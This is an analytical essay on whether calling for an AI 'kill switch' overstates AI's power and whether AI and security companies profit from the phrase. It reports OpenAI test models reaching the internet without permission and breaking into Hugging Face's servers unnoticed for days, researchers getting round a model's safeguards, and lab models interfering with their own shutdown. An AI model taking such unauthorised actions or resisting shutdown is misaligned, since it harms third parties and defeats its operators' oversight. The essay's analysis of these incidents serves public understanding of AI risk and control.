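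Tests can measure what models are able to do, rather than what they happened to do in an incident. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the British government's AI Security Institute on 1 December, reported results from the institute's hardest simulated company network. The network had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Both of the OpenAI models in the title took it over without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, never took it over.

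The results came with conditions:

- The institute turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and says the results do not reflect how the public versions perform with safeguards on.
- No security team was watching the network.
- A mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

The last two come from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

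The lack of a security team is probably the most important difference between the test and real life, since Hugging Face's staff and software caught the OpenAI models. Turning off the safeguards matters less than it may seem. With them off, the test is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can do with the model, but a good guide to what the model could do if somebody got round the safeguards or if a developer left them off during its own tests, as OpenAI did in July.

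Other tests show these models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the top category.

AI systems have quickly become better at hacking, so a description of what they can do may be accurate when written and badly out of date a year later. According to the AI Security Institute, a model finished the institute's earlier, easier test network for the first time in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February estimate that the length of hacking task a frontier model can do reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9).

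### How much harm AI has done

A call for a kill switch suggests that an AI system could cause an emergency. The companies' disclosures describe stolen passwords, copied data and a lot of work for security staff, but none reports that anyone was hurt. They still show that an emergency is possible, because a model that can take over a software company's servers might also be able to take over a hospital's.

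Criminals using AI are a larger problem at present than AI systems acting on their own. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the rise in AI's abilities. In late November, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, against organisations in several sectors. The agency added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel"; AI was helping attackers do familiar things faster and more cheaply.

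In these attacks the AI does what its user wants, and the victims are still harmed. "Kill switch" misleads listeners about the kind of danger, even where it doesn't exaggerate the size, because they are likely to imagine a machine that has stopped obeying people.

Some people who call for kill switches are thinking of human extinction. Nothing that happened in 2026 comes close to that, but their forecast is about future systems. It exaggerates what AI can do now only if listeners mistake it for a description of present systems.

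### How hard AI systems are to stop

RAND scientist Michael Vermeer told Hall that a local cut-off is "technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible. He based the distinction on who controls the machines. If a company runs a model on its own servers, cutting the power or disconnecting the network may be enough. Security experts can also isolate a system with existing tools, as long as they know where it is running. Vermeer has considered the much more speculative idea of using "hunter/killer" AI agents to track down and disrupt a rogue system that had spread around the world.

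Mark Nitzberg called the AI kill switch more an aspiration than a reality. He also thinks the people in charge of it might need to decide whether to use it before they had all the information.

The Hugging Face incident supports both men. OpenAI's timeline shows how long it took the company to understand what was going on:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees a model using the internet without permission, but the significance doesn't reach the people who later handle the incident |
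| 4–5 July | The models' activity crashes an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and the models find another way onto the internet |
| 11–12 July | The models break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
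| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the break-in |

Once OpenAI realised that its models were misbehaving, it could stop the test runs. It later deactivated the prototype and locked away its weights, and no model prevented any of this. But for eight days after the first intrusion into Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI knew what the models were doing, so nobody stopped them, and even a perfect kill switch would not have helped.

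Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't readily stop it. The models did act against their operators' wishes. Whether they also met the second condition depends on whether operators who don't know there is anything to stop count as unable to stop it. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that models like these make loss of control possible, which seems fair.

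In laboratory tests, some models have sometimes interfered with their own shutdown, but such tests don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

### Why Anthropic switched off two models in June

The largest shutdown of frontier models in 2026 did not involve a runaway system. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

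Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software weaknesses. In one case, the model also showed how to exploit the weakness. After learning of the researchers' findings, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered those inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

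The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could be sure of complying only by cutting off everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow gap in the safeguards was no reason to recall a product used by "hundreds of millions of people". The company later tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could identify the same weaknesses. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check the finding.

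The company then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of almost three weeks.

The shutdown of Fable 5 was not an emergency stop in the engineering sense, which means interrupting something dangerous that a machine is doing. Fable 5 was working normally for its customers and had not escaped, resisted anyone or attacked anything. Officials restricted who could have it because they worried about what people might use it for, and the restriction unintentionally became a full shutdown because Anthropic could not check users' nationality.

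The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a frontier model worldwide at very short notice, so a listener who infers from "kill switch" that nobody could turn off such a model is wrong. But cutting off OpenAI's customers in the same way would not have helped Hugging Face a month later, because the models that attacked it were running inside OpenAI's own tests.

### Models that anyone can download

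A developer who has published a model's weights can't withdraw the copies that people have downloaded. Each copy is as easy to switch off as any other program, but only for the person running it, and nobody has a list of all the copies. A criminal who uses one to break into companies won't switch it off at the developer's request.

Downloadable models are weaker than the best closed ones, but not by much. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises a comparison in which recent downloadable models did about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute was testing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the gap stays the same, people will be able to download a model with similar abilities in the first half of 2027, but the institute warns that its comparison doesn't predict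 whether downloadable models will match the latest jumps in ability.

The British cyber agency gives "cheap, capable open models" as one reason for the recent rise in attacks. The phrase "kill switch" makes such models sound easier to stop than they are.

### What people think AI can do

The premise depends on both what AI can do and what people believe it can do, but most polls about AI don't measure those beliefs.

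A 2025 poll by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked what ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question. Nearly half of respondents thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, and about a fifth thought it follows a script of prewritten replies. Anyone who believes either probably underrates AI agents, because a program that can only look things up or follow a script can't work out for itself how to get into a company's servers.

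People may overrate AI in other ways. In a 2024 study by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two-thirds of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have some capacity for conscious experience. Experts disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious, but no test has shown that ChatGPT is. People who attribute feelings to a chatbot may also be too quick to imagine that it would resent being turned off.

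Both surveys predate the events of 2026, which may have changed people's minds. But many people never heard about those events, including most participants in the Engagious focus groups. Their reactions to the break-in suggest they had been underestimating what AI agents could do.

Whether the phrase misleads someone therefore depends on how powerful they already thought AI was. Suppose "kill switch" raises someone's rating of AI's power by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which is about the effect that headlines on extinction had. Someone who started more than an eighth of a point too low ends up closer to the truth, and anyone who started higher ends up further from it. If the right rating is 4, for example, the phrase corrects part of the error of someone who moves from 3.5 to 3.75, but misleads someone who moves from 4 to 4.25.

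Nobody can say what the right rating is on a scale of how powerful AI is, so we can't count how many people the phrase would help or mislead. But critics of the phrase have to show that people weren't underrating AI before they heard it.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument that alarming language overstates AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and organisations needed time to adapt. They distinguish what a system can do in a test from the power it has in the world, which depends on what people let it do. They regard a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals as a speculative risk, and prefer to control AI with the kinds of safety measures that other industries use.

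The events of 2026 cast doubt on part of this view. OpenAI's models got onto the internet without the company's permission, so what people permit does not firmly limit what a system can do. The incident also weakens the argument that success in tests means little in practice, because OpenAI concluded that abilities its models had shown in simulations "do apply in real-world settings".

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that much of what happened looks normal. Most of the other developers' models got in by basic means, such as exposed passwords, and the organisations they attacked could have prevented this with ordinary precautions. A competent security team at Hugging Face stopped the most serious attack. OpenAI's remedies were better monitoring, stronger isolation and clearer rules about who can stop a test, all of which would be familiar at a bank or a chemical plant.

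Both sides have a point. The incidents show that AI agents can do more without permission than most people expected, and that familiar methods, properly applied, work against them. Neither conclusion counts against kill switches, which normal technologies also have. Someone who thinks of AI as a powerful but ordinary machine has as much reason to want an emergency stop as someone who fears a superintelligence.

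### The same sentence in 2023 and 2026

A politician might say of a new AI model, "It needs a kill switch, because it could break into other companies' computers and carry on until somebody stops it."

In March 2023 the newest model was OpenAI's GPT-4. Before its release, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether it could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and found it ineffective at all three. The Air Force drone story, the most famous that year about an AI defying its operator, described something that never happened. The politician would have been exaggerating what GPT-4 could do, though the same words could have been a reasonable warning about later models.

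The sentence is accurate as a description of OpenAI's research prototype in July 2026, which broke into another company's computers and continued until people stopped it.

The table compares what a listener might infer from the politician's remark with the facts in both years. It covers all four parts of perceived power.

| Inference | GPT-4 in 2023 | Frontier models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It can get past security controls | Exaggerated | Fair, at least with its safeguards off |
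| It could do serious harm by itself | Exaggerated | Fair for break-ins and stolen data; a forecast for anything like mass deaths |
| It acts without instructions | Exaggerated | Fair, though the models were trying to complete a task that people had set |
| Nobody can stop it | False | False for models on a developer's servers; close to true for all the copies of a downloadable model |

The critics' third premise was therefore right in 2023. It is mostly wrong about the capability, harm and independence of the frontier models of late 2026, but it still holds for anyone who takes "kill switch" to mean that AI systems hate us or that their developers cannot turn them off.

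The phrase still exaggerates the power of most AI that people use. The politician's sentence would be absurd about a shop's chatbot that can only give the opening hours, and it would exaggerate the risk from ChatGPT with its safeguards on. Whether "AI needs a kill switch" is fair or wildly exaggerated therefore depends on the system being described.

The date of a claim about AI capabilities can matter even within a single year. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was testing in July 2026, cannot take over the AI Security Institute's hardest test network by itself, but GPT-6 Astra, which the institute was testing by September, can do so.

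## Whether AI companies gain from the phrase

The critics' fourth premise is that those who use the phrase "kill switch", AI companies in particular, gain from it. They argue that a company that warns of danger is advertising, because a machine that people may have to stop in an emergency sounds worth buying. Their examples are mostly warnings about extinction, lost jobs and hacking, so the argument covers calls for kill switches only as another way of talking about danger.

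### The hype critique

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for technology criticism that, in the words of *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), "both needs and feeds on hype". He meant critics who accept a seller's claims and then worry about them. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies the idea to emotion AI, software that supposedly reads people's feelings. Campaigners who warn of what this software could do if it worked can reinforce its makers' claim that it works.

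People make the same mistake if they demand a kill switch only because a company has boasted about its model, but not if they demand one because Hugging Face, which had no reason to flatter OpenAI, found intruders on its servers.

Vinsel's complaint can be valid even if no one is being cynical. Others have since given his word a second meaning. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, uses it for companies that exaggerate the dangers of their own products to promote them. This is a claim about the companies' motives, so it needs different evidence than Vinsel's complaint does.

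The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna worry most about regulators. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they argue that AI companies talk about imaginary catastrophes while their technology contributes to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft. Hanna told KQED that hype sells through the fear of missing out. A manager who doesn't buy AI imagines competitors getting ahead.

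The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made the commercial argument most fully in *We should worry more about AI's creators than AI itself* (2023). She says that vague talk of world-destroying machines lets people imagine unlimited abilities. A buyer may think that if AI might one day wipe out humanity, it must be able to do something for their business now. She adds that such talk drew attention away from a European law that would have made OpenAI disclose the copyrighted material it used. Brian Merchant wrote in the Los Angeles Times that year that OpenAI wanted AI doomsaying to be everywhere, as quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*.

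The argument has four steps:

1. Talk of danger makes a product seem capable.
2. Products that seem capable attract customers and investors.
3. Companies know this.
4. They therefore talk of danger.

### Whether danger attracts buyers

The first step has some experimental support, since Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe. But a product can be dangerous because it is skilled or because it is unreliable, and only skill is worth paying for. A company might like customers to think that its model can find any weakness in a network, but not that the model may attack the network while editing a spreadsheet. "Kill switch" suggests unreliability more than skill, so it is a poor way to advertise a model.

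Warnings may also help a company by making it sound honest. The State of AI, a business newsletter, argues that a firm seems truthful when it admits its product's drawbacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related point in an August comment quoted by Willison (2026). He rejected the idea of a cheerful marketing campaign because most people find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive, and he thought that actually curing cancer would work better.

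The evidence about ordinary customers mostly counts against the second step. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) cites polls in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and only 22 per cent of Generation Z were excited about it, though people can dislike a product and still buy it. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better* (Angelo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wanted industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric. Serazio, who thinks doomsday warnings are part of the sales pitch, studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, so companies evidently prefer their advertising to show AI helping people.

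Investors might react differently, since they care about how large a business could become. The State of AI uses "apocalypse premium" for the extra value and attention a company gains by presenting its product as dangerously powerful and not merely useful. Olson gives the example of DeepMind, whose founders spoke openly about the existential threat of AI when they raised money from venture capitalists such as Peter Thiel. They also promised to build a machine that surpassed human abilities, so that promise may have attracted Thiel despite the threat.

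A more recent example is Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, for which it filed a 335-page document with the American financial regulator on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors, 28 per cent of the total. SpaceX had used 38 pages out of more than 250 for its risk factors, or about 15 per cent at most. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

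In those pages, Anthropic treats danger as a threat to its business, through accidents, regulation and damage to its reputation. The law requires companies to disclose what could hurt shareholders, and a company that leaves out a known risk invites lawsuits, so the pages shouldn't be read as an advertisement. The founders' letter in the same document fits the critics' argument much better, because it is meant to persuade. The founders use the danger as evidence of the power when they write that "To build AI is to harness cognition itself" and that anything so powerful can do harm as well as good.

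### Whether companies act as if danger sells

Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) reports that AI executives softened their warnings about lost jobs in the summer of 2026, just as people expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had been "pretty wrong" about the effect on office work, and Amodei suggested that cheaper AI could create demand for workers. If companies believed that danger sells, they would presumably talk about it most when they needed money, so these executives evidently didn't think that every frightening forecast helped them. They may see warnings of extinction differently, since an investor might be fascinated by those but frightened by forecasts of unemployment.

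A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their*, gives the fullest reply to the third and fourth steps. It argues that people were worrying about advanced AI before any of today's leading developers existed, and that the companies spend their own money on safety research and sometimes delay releases. It adds that Amodei published an optimistic essay about the future in 2024, while Anthropic was raising money, and that Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI don't talk about catastrophe in the same way, though they would if it were good marketing.

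The last of these points is weaker than it looks, because companies in the same industry can sensibly use different sales pitches, as carmakers do with safety and speed. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, notes that Anthropic has long presented itself as the most responsible of the leading developers. That reputation is worth more if customers think AI is dangerous, so warnings could make money for Anthropic even if they would hurt Meta. Spending on safety could be part of the same strategy. The differences between companies do rule out a single plan that the whole industry follows. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that in May an Anthropic co-founder warned at a Vatican conference that AI could displace workers on a very large scale, while Altman was calling a jobs apocalypse unlikely.

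Talk of danger also invites regulation, but critics say large companies want rules that they can help write and that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of such "regulatory capture". Bode, whose politics are very different, makes a similar charge in *Selling You The End Of The World*, saying that executives want to scare lawmakers into passing rules "they get to write".

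That could explain why a company would support testing or licensing, but it can't easily explain support for measures that would stop the company from selling its product. If a company exaggerates the danger of its models, officials may believe it too and restrict them. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the fears of "the very people building this technology" when he said he would propose a pause in AI development and a ban on superintelligence. In June, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from every customer for almost three weeks because officials thought the model too dangerous for foreigners to use.

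### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Some people who warn about AI have no product to sell. The LessWrong post mentions Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who was prepared to give up millions of dollars in OpenAI shares to speak freely.

Coxon provided the most prominent example of 2026. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving Anthropic, which he had joined only a few months earlier because of its reputation for safety. He had spent about three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Huamani, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

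The denial proves little by itself, since a marketer would deny it too. Coxon's resignation is better evidence, because he gave up his job. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar said that Coxon no longer had anything to gain. Former employees of young companies sometimes keep shares, so leaving doesn't always end their financial interest. But someone who wanted those shares to rise would be very unlikely to ask governments to slow the whole industry down.

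Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers choose their words in public "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. This is one man's account of private conversations, but if it is accurate, the companies were understating their worries, which is the reverse of what the critics allege. Evan Hubinger supported Coxon's warning and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, but he still works at Anthropic, where he leads alignment research.

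Several critics accept that these people are sincere. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Serazio thinks their warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not". This is a fair reply, since a company can profit from an employee's honest fear. But critics who make it give up the fourth step, that companies talk of danger in order to sell AI, and claim only that such talk helps to sell it.

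It is doubtful that AI companies gained from Coxon's post. Fortune (2026) attributes its success partly to a public backlash that hardly existed when Hinton left Google in 2023. Readers who already resented data centres were unlikely to respond by buying a subscription. Jones objects that Coxon gave no evidence and little detail about how AI would kill everyone, which may be a good reason to doubt the forecast but is irrelevant to who profits.

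### What a motive does to a claim

A company that gains from calling its AI dangerous may still be right, just as a roofer who would profit from the repair may be right that your roof leaks. But the motive affects how much you learn from the warning. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that a company's new model is dangerous, and that companies would give a warning 90 per cent of the time if their models were dangerous and 30 per cent of the time if they were harmless. A warning is then three times as likely if the model is dangerous, so it raises the odds of danger from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43 per cent.

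Now suppose that warnings are such good advertising that companies with harmless models issue them 90 per cent of the time too. You then learn nothing from the warning, and should still think the chance is 20 per cent, not zero. Critics who prove that a company gains from its warnings have given us a reason to ignore what the company says and look for other evidence, such as tests by outsiders or reports from victims, but they haven't shown that the model is any more likely to be harmless.

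Selective reporting can mislead even when every statement is true. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) discusses system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model and what went wrong. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included an alarming story, which the writer Yuval Noah Harari and others have repeated, but left out the prompts and help people had given the model. A reader who knew how much people had helped would have been less impressed by GPT-4, and probably less afraid of it. The article suggests that such stories may be "the best advertising money can't buy" and points out that companies publish the cards voluntarily.

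### Models too dangerous to release

Restricted releases are a good test of the hype critique because the company makes a specific claim about danger that others can later check. In 2019 OpenAI said it would withhold GPT-2, a model that wrote passages of text, because people might misuse it, then released it some months later. In a Japanese summary of Thomas Germain's BBC article on why AI companies want people to fear them, TechFeed counts this as an early case of a pattern. Germain remarks that McDonald's never claims to have made a burger so terrifyingly delicious that selling it would be unethical.

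GPT-2 is weak compared with any current chatbot, and OpenAI's delay in releasing it now seems excessive. OpenAI may still have been sincere, since a company that is unsure what people will do with a new technology may sensibly wait a few months and find that little happens. But anyone who remembered GPT-2 had some reason to be sceptical the next time an AI company warned that its model was dangerous.

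On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of a large increase in the model's capabilities. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an article treating the announcement as an example of "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a 1970s term for a marketing tactic. Bender told the BBC that such warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

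Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". He compared Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb and then offers, "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. Altman had a motive to criticize Anthropic, since he sells a competing product, and his own company had done much the same with GPT-2.

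Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic had emphasised both abilities, and Neowin repeats Anthropic's statement that the model had discovered "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities". That number could be correct even if the model isn't much better at finding flaws than older ones, so it may have impressed people more than it should have.

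The claim about exploiting flaws matters more for deciding whether to restrict a model, because an attacker has to exploit a flaw to do damage. The evidence supports Anthropic on that claim, and "unsubstantiated" was too strong. The announcement was probably also good publicity, but Anthropic gave up sales to everyone outside the selected group until 9 June, when it released Fable 5 with safeguards.

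### Companies that sell kill switches

Some companies gain from the phrase much more directly because they sell products called kill switches, such as Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch. Straiker promoted its own with a warning quoted by SecurityBrief US: "Every enterprise deploying AI agents will eventually face a rogue agent moment."

The best-known of these products comes from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, which launched its "AI Kill Switch" in Barcelona on 3 November 2026. Many agents send a request to an AI model whenever they need to decide what to do next. A business can route those requests through a gateway, a piece of software that passes them on. When an authorised person uses the switch, the gateway stops passing on the agent's requests, so the agent gets no more answers, but its code stays where it is. CrowdStrike's software can detect what an agent is doing, but Subin (2026)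 reported for CNBC, in *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, that a human must decide to cut the agent off and can later restore its access.

This control is useful but limited. It doesn't shut down the model, which keeps answering everyone else, and it can't affect an agent whose requests bypass the gateway. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes the Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik, who calls a kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". It may prevent further actions, but it won't necessarily recover data the agent has read or cancel payments the agent has started.

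CrowdStrike's press release offered "the ultimate human control over AI agents" and said that a defender could terminate an agent where it runs and stop it from launching again. But EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that only control over model access was available on launch day. Termination on the customer's own computers was due "soon", without a date, and controls for cloud services and browsers were still in development. A blog post by CrowdStrike (2026) claimed less, describing control over model access as a foundation for wider containment. As recently as September, a CrowdStrike executive had told SiliconANGLE that the company had no kill switch in the form customers might expect.

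The press release exaggerates the switch's power more than the AI's. A customer who read only the release might think agents are easier to stop than they are, while critics of the phrase usually fear the opposite.

CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, called the protection of AI agents a huge market for his company, according to *CrowdStrike 宣称能立即阻止失控 AI 智能体* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage. Kurtz also said that business customers had told Anthropic they could not deploy its AI without CrowdStrike's protection. He has an interest in saying so, but if this is true, the same fear that leads businesses to buy CrowdStrike's product had been holding up sales of Anthropic's.

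We can learn little from investors' reaction to the launch. 财联社's *CrowdStrike出手对付失控智能体，推出“AI终止开关”切断权限！* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike's shares rose by more than 1 per cent that day. Share prices often move that much for no obvious reason, and the company had announced two acquisitions and a partnership with Anthropic at the same time. The shares had also fallen about 12 per cent since their record in early October.

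### Whom the motive argument fits

The argument that companies use the phrase because they gain from it fits security companies best. They profit when businesses use AI agents but don't trust them, and a name like "AI Kill Switch" reminds customers of the danger while presenting the product as a remedy. Buyers should therefore ask for test results and a list of what the switch can't reach, as they would with any other safety product.

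The idea that AI companies gain from "kill switch" language is only partly true of developers. They can gain from describing a model as dangerously skilled, especially if they alone decide who may use it. Anthropic can gain more than most because it markets itself as the careful developer. Developers gain much less from the idea that their models might disobey. A legal duty to maintain a kill switch would also cost them money and give officials a way to interrupt their business. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, used the phrase to attack California's bill, so it hoped to gain by making the switch, rather than the AI, sound frightening.

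The argument hardly works for researchers who resign, and it works little better for academics, although they may enjoy the attention. Campaigners and politicians can gain things like donations, book sales and votes, but these don't depend on whether anyone buys AI, and Sanders would presumably be pleased if his warnings put people off it.
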